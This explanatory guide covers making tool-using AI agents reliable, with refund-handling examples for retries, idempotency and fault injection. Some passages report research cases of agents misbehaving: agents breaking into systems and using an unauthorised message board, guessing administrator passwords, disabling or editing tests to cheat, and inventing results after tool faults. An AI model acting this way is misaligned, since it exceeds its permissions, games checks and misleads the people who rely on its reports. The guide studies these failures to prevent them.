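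A clean test result before release is weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the real break-ins. It has since added a test task with no permitted solution. The shop could similarly add a test ticket that the agent can't resolve within the rules, such as a request to refund an item on someone else's order, and check that the agent stops and explains why.

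### Faults in frameworks and tool descriptions

The shop may not have written its own loop, since many developers build on an agent framework, a library of ready-made code for calling models, running tools and storing conversations. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) found that 96% of the most popular agent projects use more than one framework. A fault in a framework can affect every agent built on it.

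*LOGICHUNTER* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) looks for such faults in three frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. The tool has a language model write small programs that use each framework correctly, based on its documentation and code from real projects. It then changes these programs to use unusual but permitted inputs and adds a check on each result. When a program fails, an agent investigates by reading the documentation and source code and running the program again. The tool reports a bug only if four separate investigations agree.

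It found 40 previously unknown bugs, of which developers have confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Of the 40, 32 gave wrong results without any error message, and 14 were in the code that connects to models and outside services. In one bug, LlamaIndex was supposed to ignore duplicate entries in a store of facts. It stored each entry as a Python list but searched for duplicates using a tuple. Python never treats a list and a tuple as equal, so LlamaIndex added every duplicate. If the shop kept its list of refunded items this way, its check for repeat refunds would never find a match.

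In a sample of 1,000 failed tests, only 28 revealed real bugs. The investigating agent found about 20 of those bugs and raised about two false alarms. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to faults that depend on a database's contents or a live service's replies. The shop's own tests can cover some of these faults if they run through the real framework and replace only the model and the outside services. The shop should rerun those tests before it accepts a new version of the framework.

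Even when a tool works correctly, its description can also mislead the model, which has no other information about the tool. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests descriptions in two ways. The first looks for crashes. A program tries many inputs on the tool until some cause an error, and a language model then writes an ordinary request that would lead an agent to use the same input. The second looks for wrong answers by phrasing one request in several ways, such as "grocery store near San Jose" and "supermarket near SJ USA". It flags the request if the agent's tool calls differ, the tool's replies differ, and a language model finds that the answer doesn't match the one it expected.

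The search for wrong answers flagged 1,156 requests. Milev and colleagues checked them by hand and found that 622 were real failures and 534, or 46%, were false alarms. Two simpler methods, which just asked a language model for troublesome requests, found 11 and 15 real failures. In one case, a user wanted cancer papers from 2020 and the agent returned one from 2024. The description of its tool for PubMed, a medical database, didn't explain how to search by date, so the agent put "2020" among the search words. Adding the date format to the description fixed this.

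Rewriting tool descriptions using the failed requests raised success from 22% to 33% on file-management tasks for one set of tools, and from 63% to 69% on GitHub tasks. The agent in these experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini, and current models probably handle vague descriptions better. But no model can infer a shop's private conventions, such as whether the refund for an item includes its delivery charge. The shop can use the rephrasing method with little effort by writing ten versions of the same complaint and checking that they all lead to the same item.

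Descriptions can also be a source of security tests. *ToFu* (2026) uses a language model to match each of a tool's arguments with security checks. It then runs the tool on generated inputs and reports a violation if the tool accepts an input that a check has flagged.

### What open-source projects leave untested

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. Of these, 87% had conventional tests and 61% had security or safety tests, but only eight (5%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The study recorded whether such tests existed, not how well they worked.

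The mutation tests by Xiong and colleagues come closer to measuring quality. On average, the ten agents' tests executed 44% of the harness code that depends on the model's output and caught 34% of the inserted faults. HarnessTester found 122 bugs in recent versions of these agents, 88 of them previously unknown, for about $82 in model use. One bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use masks passwords and keys in its saved history, but it left a secret in a nested list readable. A refund agent that masks customers' addresses in its logs could leak them in the same way.

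Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decision points, where the model's output determines what the harness does. Existing tests tried every outcome at 38% of the decision points that handle tool calls, but at only 18% of those that handle the results or recover from errors. Tool calls are easy to write tests for because they have a fixed format, but testing an error at the fifth step requires recreating the four steps before it. Yet poor recovery from errors caused most of the failures that Li and colleagues found.

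## Handling timeouts, retries and uncertain outcomes

When an agent makes many calls, at least one will often fail. If each call independently has a 2% chance of failing, about 18% of ten-call tasks (1 − 0.98^10) will include at least one failure, as will about 8% of the shop's four-call refunds. If the harness retried each failed call once, and the retry also had a 2% chance of failing, about 0.4% of ten-call tasks would include a call that failed both times.

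Retries usually help less than that, because a payment service that is down now will probably still be down a second later. Long tasks can also use up an agent's budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), agents completed 91% of tasks that needed two chained calls. If calls had failed independently at the rate this implies, about 52% of 14-call tasks would have succeeded, but 85% did. At 30 calls none succeeded, mainly because the runs used up their budget of 128,000 tokens. Every error message and repeated request that passes through the model uses some of that budget.

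An agent can still complete a task after a failed call. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on scientific work. Among its Claude Code runs, 94% of those that passed included at least one tool error, compared with 81% of those that didn't pass.

### Sorting failures by the right response

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that a tool call can fail because of a wrong argument, an unavailable outside service, or a malformed reply that the agent's code doesn't check. Only an outage is likely to go away by itself. *GraphFlow* (2026) describes an automation system for medical clinics in which nearly all failures came from outside systems. Retrying would not have fixed common causes such as staff lacking permission to place orders and duplicated or deleted patient records.

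The harness should therefore sort failures by what to do next:

| Response | When it fits | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A brief fault in a call that is safe to repeat | The order lookup loses its connection |
| Wait, then retry | The service is overloaded or limits how often it accepts requests | The payment service replies "too many requests" |
| Change the request | The request is wrong and the model can correct it | The model names item 5 on an order with two items |
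| Ask a person | Someone else has to repair or decide something | The payment key has expired |
| Stop | A rule forbids the action | The item already has a refund |

Web services return a numeric status code with each reply, which makes much of this sorting easy. Sample code from AWS retries after status codes such as "too many requests" and "gateway timeout", and stops after any it doesn't recognise. That default is sensible for looking up an order but risky for a refund, because a gateway timeout means that a server between the client and the payment service stopped waiting for an answer, and the payment service may already have paid. The harness has to check what happened to the refund before placing it in any row of the table.

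### Timeouts and deadlines

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, lists timeouts, retries and backoff as essential tools for coping with failures. Backoff means waiting longer after each failed attempt.

A timeout limits how long one attempt can take. If it is too long, the agent waits on a dead service, and if it is too short, the harness gives up on calls that were about to succeed. Nextpoint's *Article Review*, a summary of Amazon's advice, explains that Amazon's engineers pick an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and then look up the time within which the service answers 99.9% of requests. If that is 10 seconds for the shop's payment service, a 10-second timeout will cut off about ten good refunds in every 10,000, and the shop won't know whether it has paid them.

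The summary also recommends a separate timeout for opening the connection. If the connection for a refund never opens, the payment service can't have received the request, so the harness can safely try again.

A deadline limits the whole task, including retries. Without one, a task can take much longer than the timeout for a single attempt. Four attempts of 10 seconds each, with waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds between them, can take 47 seconds. Suppose a customer is waiting in a chat window and the shop has set a 30-second deadline. If the first two attempts time out, the third starts after 23 seconds, with 7 seconds left. The harness should shorten that attempt's timeout to 7 seconds or not start it, and it should not start the fourth. A refund requested by email can have a deadline of several hours, so the harness can wait out a short outage.

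### Waits, retry budgets and circuit breakers

Doubling the wait after each failure gives a struggling service time to recover, but callers that fail together and wait equally long will retry together, as AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns. Suppose the shop is handling 200 refunds when the payment service starts rejecting requests. If every request waits one second before its first retry and two before its second, all 200 return together, and so do any that fail again. The usual remedy is jitter, which randomizes each wait. For example, the harness could spread out the 200 requests by picking a random time between zero and the current limit for each one. Brooker's *Jitter* (2015) recommends jitter for distributed systems generally. AWS advises developers to test that their software adds it, since they can't assume that a library does.

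Spreading retries out doesn't reduce their number, and several layers of software may each retry independently. In the refund agent, the payment company's code library might make three attempts per request. The harness might call the library three times, and the model might request the refund three times after seeing errors. One intended refund then produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. This can happen by accident because some libraries, including some of AWS's own, retry by default.

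The shop should let only one layer retry. The harness is the best choice because it can check which calls are safe to repeat and how much time is left. The programmer can switch off retries in the payment library, and the harness can count a repeated request from the model towards the same limit as its own retries.

A retry budget limits retries across all tasks. If the shop sends 1,000 payment requests an hour and allows four attempts at each, an outage can raise the load to 4,000 an hour. A budget that caps retries at 10% of ordinary requests would hold it to 1,100. AWS currently recommends setting a maximum number of retries or a maximum elapsed time, partly to avoid backlogs that keep a system overloaded after the original fault has ended.

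A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. For example, after five failures in a row, the harness could block all payment requests for 30 seconds and then let one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the harness blocks requests for another 30 seconds. Engineers at the retailer Zalando, quoted by sysdesign-wiki, recommend considering a circuit breaker whenever a team enables retries. All the shop's running agents should share one breaker, or each will have to detect the outage through its own failed calls. The breaker should count only faults in the service, so that other refunds aren't blocked when the service correctly refuses five that are too large.

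### A $30 refund that times out

Retries are most dangerous when the service has acted but its reply doesn't arrive. Here is what could happen to the refund for the broken item:

| Time | At the payment service | What the harness knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The request arrives | It has sent the request |
| 2 seconds | The service refunds $30 | Nothing new |
| 3 seconds | The service sends a confirmation, which never arrives | Nothing new |
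| 10 seconds | The refund is complete | It has no reply and stops waiting |

The right-hand column would be the same if the request had got lost on the way and no money had moved. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, identify three unsafe ways to proceed:

- The harness sends the refund again. If the first one went through, the customer gets $60 for a $30 item.
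- It assumes success and emails the customer. If the first request never arrived, the email confirms a refund that doesn't exist.
- It tries to undo the refund by charging the customer $30. If there was no refund, the customer has now paid $110 for goods that cost $80.

The harness can avoid all three by waiting, but then the refund may never be finished. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no harness design can solve this alone. The service has to recognise a repeated request and return the original result, offer a way to look up what happened, or give the caller a lasting acknowledgement. They derive this from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later. Databases that commit a change together have a similar problem, but they settle it with a shared recovery procedure, which the shop's harness and an outside payment company don't have.

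### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The harness sends it with the refund request, and the payment service stores it alongside the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without issuing another refund. In the example, the harness could resend the request at 11 seconds and receive the confirmation it missed.

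The key has to be tied to the refund the shop intends to make. The identifier that comes with each of the model's tool calls won't work as the key, because if the model requests the refund again after a timeout, the new call will have a new identifier and the payment service will treat it as a new refund.

The shop allows one refund per item, so the harness can build the key from the order and item numbers, as in `order-1042-item-2`. The key should not include the ticket number, because the same customer may open a second ticket about the same item. If the shop allowed several partial refunds for one item, it would have to number each approved refund and save that number before sending the first request.

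The harness should also save the amount and reuse it for retries. If the model's first request is for $30 and its second is for $50, the harness should treat this as a conflict and not send the second request. It should accept a new amount only after it has established what happened to the first request.

A service may ignore idempotency keys or delete them after a while, so a retry the following week could pay the refund twice. The shop therefore still needs its own check for earlier refunds on the same item.

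An agent can't rely on a tool's labels to find out whether the tool accepts keys. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry. Of these, 74% had at least one of the four standard labels, but the share falls to 53% without one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools. The idempotent label has no place for a key, and none of the four covers how to look up an outcome or reverse an action. MCP has an experimental feature that gives the caller a reference number for a long-running job, but the reply containing that number can get lost too. The shop therefore has to read each provider's documentation and add these details to its tool inventory.

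### Finding out what happened

Idempotency keys prevent a second payment, but they don't tell the harness whether the first one happened unless it asks again. It also has to remember that there is something to ask about. If the harness crashes after sending the refund and keeps no record, it will restart without knowing that it ever sent one. A safer procedure has six steps:

1. Save the order, item, amount and key in a database, and mark the refund as "sending".
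2. Send the request with the key.
3. If a confirmation arrives, mark the refund as complete and let the agent send the email.
4. If nothing arrives, or the harness restarts and finds a refund still marked "sending", ask the payment service for the refunds on that order.
5. If the refund is there, mark it as complete. If it isn't, wait briefly and send the request again with the same key.
6. If the service can't give a clear answer before the deadline, mark the refund as unresolved and pass it to a person. Send no confirmation email.

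Step 5 includes a wait because a refund in progress may not appear in the list yet. Reusing the key prevents a second refund if the first one appears later. If the payment service allows it, the harness should also attach its own identifier to each refund so that it can distinguish this refund from an earlier one for $30.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) measured how much each part of such a procedure contributes. Xu built a program that carries out an agent's tool calls and connected it to a test system that could add an alert, update a ticket or change a case's state. A separate record tracked what actually happened in the test system. Xu caused ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after an action, lost replies and repeated requests. The experiment reused 96 saved model responses from 24 cases and ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

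The full version saved each action before sending it, used idempotency keys and checked the test system after a crash. Xu compared it with simpler versions and with versions that lacked one group of features. The results below were the same on both platforms:

| Comparison | Full version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions after a crash or repeated request, against each simpler version | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 |
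| Actions with no final record, against a version without the saved action records | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 |
| Successful recoveries, against the same version | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Outcomes still unknown after a crash, against a version that didn't check the test system | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The study's title refers to the version in the last row, which had both the keys and the saved records. It never repeated an action, but it couldn't determine any of the outcomes. With the refund agent, the customer would have received exactly $30, but the shop wouldn't have known and couldn't have sent the email.

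Xu couldn't confirm that the lost or delayed replies in the original trials had happened as planned, so Xu ran a second set of trials. Each simpler version repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none. All the repeats involved adding alerts or updating tickets. No version moved a case to a new state twice, because the test system first checked that the case was still in its old state. A payment service could offer the same protection by accepting a condition such as "only if this item has no refund yet".

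The full version completed about three actions a second on Windows, compared with 21 for the simplest version. That is still more than 10,000 refunds an hour, so speed shouldn't stop a shop from using this design. A bigger drawback is that the program did not mark an action as finished unless it could save evidence of it. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Leaving them unresolved is probably the right choice for refunds, provided that somebody checks them.

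Xu wrote all the versions and the test system, and the simpler versions had no means of recovery, so their poor results are partly due to the study's design. The comparisons that remove one group of features are more informative. Running the same cases on a second operating system adds little independent evidence. The study shows that checking the outcome is separate from preventing repeats, but its results can't be used to predict how often a real payment service would leave a shop unsure of the outcome.

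### When an action can't be undone

If a later step fails, the harness may need compensation, a new action that makes up for an earlier one, such as cancelling a hotel room after booking it. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

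The agent could have added up the prices before it booked anything. The harness should use any free quotes or temporary holds a service offers to check the whole plan first, and it should leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until last. For a refund, this means paying the customer before sending the email. If the harness crashes between the two steps, the customer has the money and the email can follow later, whereas a crash after sending the email first would leave the customer expecting money that hasn't been sent.

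Some consequences remain even after a compensating action succeeds, because people have already reacted to the original one. If an agent mistakenly emails a customer promising a $50 refund and then sends a correction, the customer may already have spent the money. The only reliable protection is to hold the email until the refund is certain.

A compensating call, which undoes an earlier action, can itself fail or run twice, so it needs its own idempotency key and its own record. It should run only after the harness has confirmed that the original action happened. Some compensation needs a person's judgement. If the agent refunds $50 for a $30 item, recovering the extra $20 means asking the customer for it, and the shop may prefer to accept the loss.

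Some actions can be retried even when the outcome of the first attempt is uncertain. If a request to send a confirmation email times out and the mail service doesn't accept idempotency keys, retrying risks only a duplicate message, which is better than leaving the customer uninformed. But if repeating an action could be harmful, and the tool offers neither keys nor a way to look up outcomes, the harness should try once and ask a person if the outcome is uncertain.

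### What to tell the model

If a refund request times out and returns only "error: timeout", the model may guess at the outcome. It might request the refund again, tell the customer that the refund failed, or carry on as if it had worked. The harness should handle retries and check outcomes itself, then report to the model what is known, what isn't, and what the model may do next.

| Situation | Unhelpful message | Better message |
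|---|---|---|
| Wrong item number | Invalid request | Item 5 is not on this order. The order contains items 1 and 2. |
| Earlier refund | Refused | Item 2 already has a $30 refund. The shop allows one per item. Do not request another. |
| Payment service down | Service unavailable | No refund request was sent. The payment service is down. You may hand this ticket to staff. |
| Unknown outcome | Timeout | The refund may or may not have gone through. Staff will check. Do not request it again or tell the customer it is complete. |

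These messages should come from the harness's own records, because error text from an outside service can be wrong or contain a prompt injection. The harness should also enforce the instructions, since the model may not follow them. If the model again requests the refund whose outcome is uncertain, the harness should block the request.

### Making it acceptable to stop

Some tasks can't be finished, and an agent that never gives up may start looking for a way around the obstacle. This was part of the background to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test involved had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI also says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

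These figures show an association but don't establish that blocked tasks caused the agents to break the rules. Nobody assigned the tasks at random, and agents used the message board more when they had more room to reason, which may also have been when they worked longest on the hardest tasks. Still, OpenAI considers the unsolved tasks a significant factor. It also found that in training, models probed their surroundings more when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty, and were sometimes rewarded for finding a way through.

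Experiments give better evidence that agents behave differently when they have a safe way to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models programming tasks and then broke something in the environment, for example by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could fix the problem, the agents had seen enough to recognise this after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 calls on average, and 34% continued to the 80-step limit. In about 4% of runs they did something unsafe, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test, always after seeing enough evidence to stop.

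The researchers then added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents could already end a task by reporting that their work was unverified, so the change came from giving them a better way to end it and explaining when to use it. Some models hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B handed over fewer than 20% of the tasks it couldn't finish. In a separate test with that model, Chen and colleagues had the harness point out the accumulated evidence, and handovers rose from 16% to 43%.

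*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports a similar effect on programming problems with faulty tests. Agents cheated in 23.6% of runs, for example by editing the tests. A tool for reporting the fault cut this to 15.0%, a written policy against cheating cut it to 9.7%, and the two together cut it to 5.3%. With both in place, all the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before. The experiment used only nine faulty problems, and the models were selected from those already known to cheat, so the percentages may not hold for other tasks or models.

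A tool that lets an agent stop and flag a task for a person has helped some models more than others. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) let agents flag impossible tasks this way. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, but the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Teams should therefore test the tool with the model they plan to use.

An agent can also stop too soon. In ten of Chen and colleagues' runs, agents with the new tool handed over a task without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70% to 64%. If the harness handles brief faults before the model sees them, the model has fewer chances to make this mistake.

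When the shop evaluates the agent, it also has to give credit for stopping. If a manager counts every handover as a failure, the team will tend to favor whichever model persists longest. A ticket that the agent couldn't have resolved within the rules should count as a success if the agent stopped, left no unwanted side effects and explained the problem.

The explanation has to let someone else continue the work. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, another model judged that nearly all the handover notes described the obstacle and the help needed, but that 36% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or checked. For a refund, this is the most dangerous omission, because staff who don't know about the first request may pay the customer again. The harness should fill in this part from its own records: one $30 refund request for item 2, sent at 14:02 with key `order-1042-item-2`,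 outcome unknown, no email sent. The note should include a request for staff to look up that refund at the payment service before doing anything else.

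## Injecting faults to test recovery

The harness can now retry safe calls, look up refunds whose outcome is unknown and pass the rest to staff. The shop should test this recovery before a real failure occurs. If the payment service loses one confirmation in 10,000, weeks could pass before the first case, and it would involve a customer's money. Fault injection means deliberately causing failures in a test to see how the system responds. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces the modern form of the practice to Netflix, which broke parts of its own live systems on purpose. Because the shop's agent pays refunds, its faults should be injected into test copies rather than live systems.

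Fault-injection methods built for agents are recent. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) cites ChaosLLM, a method for testing the dependability of agents that call tools, which appeared at a software reliability workshop in 2025.

### Where and how to insert a fault

A test can insert a fault in the connection to the model, in a tool call, or in the network underneath both. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes software that intercepts replies from the model's provider and can, for example, cut one off after 30% of its length, which might leave the refund agent with half a tool call. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a workbench between the agent and its tools that changes what the tools return. In the network, the shop's proxy could delay or refuse a connection. This would also test the payment company's code library and its built-in retries, which a fault inserted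 at the tool call would bypass. Most of the shop's tests belong at the tool call, because a programmer can easily change a price or remove an item there.

The procedure is much the same in all three places:

1. Run a ticket several times without faults, against the imitation services, and save the traces and the final records.
2. Choose the call to break, such as the first order lookup.
3. Choose a fault, a duration and a seed, which is a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable.
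4. Reset the services and start the agent. At each tool call, the injector reads the tool's name and arguments and decides whether the fault applies.
5. If it applies, the injector changes, delays or withholds the reply. Otherwise it passes the reply on.
6. Record what the service did, what the agent received and what the agent did next.
7. Compare the final records with those from the fault-free runs.

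Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built an injector that works this way for tools connected through MCP. They ran it with the faults switched off and found no sign that the injector itself changed the results. The seed repeats the schedule of faults only if the agent makes the same calls again, which a model may not do. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, therefore tied each fault to a named tool and part of its arguments, so that the fault hit the same step whatever the agent did before it.

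A refund timeout needs two tests, because the money may or may not have moved. In the first, the injector never forwards the request. In the second, it forwards the request, lets the payment service refund $30, and discards the confirmation. Iannillo and colleagues' injector can produce errors and hangs without contacting the server, which makes it convenient but limits it to the first test.

### Six faults and three durations

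| Fault | Visible or silent | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Visible | The payment service doesn't answer within 10 seconds |
| Refusal | Visible | The order service replies "access denied" |
| Malformed reply | Visible | An error page arrives in place of the order |
| Wrong value | Silent | The lookup gives the $30 item's price as $50 |
| Stale data | Silent | The list of refunds leaves out one made this morning |
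| Incomplete data | Silent | The lookup returns one of the order's two items |

Ordinary code can detect a visible fault from the reply or the lack of one. A silent fault produces a reply in the right format, with a success code and no sign of the error.

Silent faults are common in real services. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a plausible but wrong result for at least one request. When the request misnamed a filter, ten databases ignored the filter and counted everything, which made one count 691 times too large.

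Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault clears by itself, so a test applies it to a single call. An intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault affects every call until somebody repairs the cause. To find out how common each is, Iannillo and colleagues collected problem reports from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and had a language model classify 57,240 discussions. Of the 13,824 failures with a clear type and duration, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. Explicit error messages made up 71%, wrong or invalid content 19%, and late or missing replies 10%. But few people report a fault that vanishes a second later, so these figures don't show that brief faults are rare. For the same reason, they treat this mixture of faults as a stress test.

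### Reducing 720 runs to 240

Four tools, six faults and three durations make 72 scenarios, or 720 runs at ten repeats each, and the shop would learn little from many of them.

The harness handles most visible faults before they reach the model. The shop can test all 36 of those scenarios once each with a scripted model, because the result is exact. The second version of the timeout adds six tests for the refund and email tools. Another six cover a stale or incomplete list of earlier refunds, since the policy check reads that list and the model doesn't. That makes 48 quick tests that don't need a real model.

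The real model needs to face only the message that the harness sends after its retries have failed, which reports either that a service is unavailable or that an outcome is unknown. For silent faults, the permanent version will usually do, because an agent that notices nothing wrong seldom asks again. When Kaynar and colleagues returned damaged or partial data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Stale and incomplete replies mean nothing for the email tool, which returns only an acknowledgement. Fourteen scenarios remain:

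| Scenario with the real model | Scenarios | Runs each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, stale or incomplete order | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Payment service reports a refund it never made | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Refund outcome unknown | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong, stale or incomplete ticket | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Mail service reports an email it never sent | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Email outcome unknown | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One of the four tools unavailable | 4 | 10 | 40 |

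The scenarios that could cost money get 30 runs each. If a failure never appears in ten runs, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 clean runs, the limit is about 10%.

The scenarios cut here should go back in if the shop later has the harness read each order twice and compare the results, because a transient silent fault will then behave differently from a permanent one. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running such experiments at least monthly, with written acceptance criteria for each scenario. When a refund's outcome is unknown, the criteria might be no second payment, no confirmation email and a note to staff within five minutes.

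A fixed plan also misses combinations of faults that nobody thought of. Gupta's benchmark addresses this by injecting faults at random into 5–10%, 15–20% or 25–30% of tool calls, depending on the chosen intensity. It then checks the final records against the expected ones. Its tasks include support tickets and returned goods. The shop could copy this design for an occasional overnight test. The published scores are less useful because they come from 1,280 runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which were both superseded long ago.

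### What to measure

| Measure | In the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Correct completion | One $30 refund for the right item and one email to the address on the order |
| Honest failure | The task is unfinished, and the agent reports what it couldn't do |
| Invented result | The agent states something that it never obtained or that the services' records contradict |
| Duplicate effect | The payment service lists two refunds for one item |
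| Time and cost | Seconds, tool calls and tokens from the fault to the end of the run |

The test should count duplicates in the imitation service's own records, as Xu did with a separate log.

Many dashboards report only the completion rate, the share of tasks that end with an answer. This rewards an agent for making answers up. Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases and web requests, with nine kinds of fault. They graded 525 faulted runs per agent against the known answers. In the table below, the last column adds the correct and invented answers:

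| Model | Correct | Invented | Honest failure | Gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 81.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right less often than DeepSeek-V4 and invented results more than three times as often, yet it looks better if you compare only the last column. In one run, an agent received half of a sales table, added it up, and reported $32,000 as the total revenue, when the true figure was $48,750.

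An agent can also reach the right answer without using the tool it was supposed to use. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, one agent was supposed to convert units with a tool but did the arithmetic from memory. Another model, acting as judge, gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. A refund agent that recalled a typical price instead of looking it up might also usually be right.

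*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery cost by comparing the number of calls an agent made after a fault, c, with the minimum it needed, c*. The recovery cost is 1 − c*/c for a successful run and 1 for a failed one. Suppose the order lookup fails once. The agent needs at least three more calls, to repeat the lookup, issue the refund and send the email. If it makes six, its recovery cost is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

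Testers should confirm that the fault happened before blaming or crediting the agent for a result. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. In 84 of the 307 runs where they tried to cut a result short, the reply had nothing to cut. Counting such runs as recoveries overstates how well the agent recovers.

The trace should also show whether the agent could have known that its information was false. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,191 faulted runs of simulated shop and airline tasks. In one of the faults, a tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves it unchanged. Across all the faults, there were 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. Only 17 of these runs provided that evidence before the agent first used the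 affected information. If the refund agent never saw such evidence, a better model wouldn't have helped, and the harness should have checked.

### Silent faults do the most harm

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, each run without faults and with four kinds of fault. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a prompt warning about failing tools, the models recovered from 81% of visible transient faults but only about 28% of silent ones. They recovered from 38% of visible permanent faults and about 18% of silent ones. The tools are simulated, and stopping sensibly counts as a recovery when no other route exists.

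AgentCheck shows a similar gap. Its five agent configurations passed 92% of tests with faults in running a tool, such as errors, but 48% of tests with faults in the data.

Kaynar and colleagues' results help explain the difference. Agents invented a result in 38% of runs with partial data and 15% of runs where the system denied them permission to read something. To separate the effect of the content from that of the kind of fault, the researchers then changed only what the tool returned. Agents invented results in 35% of runs when it returned partial data and 16% when it returned a plain refusal. Agents that kept retrying a failed call were mostly honest in the end. Those that invented results had mostly accepted the data the first time they saw it.

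If the shop tests only timeouts and refusals, it may conclude that its agent recovers well and miss the expensive failures, which come from orders with a missing item.

AgentChaos injected faults into the model's replies in five agent systems, using four models. Cut-off replies did more harm than crashes, because crashes set off a retry. AgentChaos's diagnosis correctly identified only 4.3% of the cut-off replies. *When Agentic Executions Fail* provides 275 recorded traces, covering ten types of fault, that developers can use to test their own diagnostic tools.

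The figures in AgentChaos don't support its conclusion that design matters to robustness but the choice of model doesn't. That conclusion relies on the systems ranking in the same order with every model, but EvoMAC's rank changed. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems tested when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second most on GPT-5.2. MapCoder, which passes work through a fixed series of steps, did lose the most with all four models, between 46 and 49 points. The system most like the refund agent, a single agent with tools, lost less than one point, though on a different set of tasks.

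Iannillo and colleagues measured the combined effect of their realistic mixture of faults. They gave 25 tasks to the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Each version ran in three agent frameworks under three conditions, with three repeats, for 1,350 runs in all. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But at least 88% of faulted runs in every group still ended normally, which is another reason not to trust the completion rate.

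The results provide little evidence about brief faults, because only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent. This was partly because the injector triggered intermittent faults less often than it should have, given its data. The tasks were also easy without faults, and a language model did the scoring. Agents built with LangChain coped somewhat better than the others, but they made fewer calls than one of the other designs and so encountered fewer faults.

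### Whether larger models recover better

Iannillo and colleagues claim in their title that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance", but their test of two models from one family can't settle the question. The larger gpt-oss model kept about the same share of its fault-free score under faults as the smaller one. The estimated difference was close to zero, but the plausible range ran from 39 percentage points in the smaller model's favour to 37 in the larger's. The larger model also finished slightly fewer faulted runs, 91.1% against 95.6%, though about half of that gap was also present without faults. Both models had limited conversation memory, which may have held back the larger one because it wrote longer replies.

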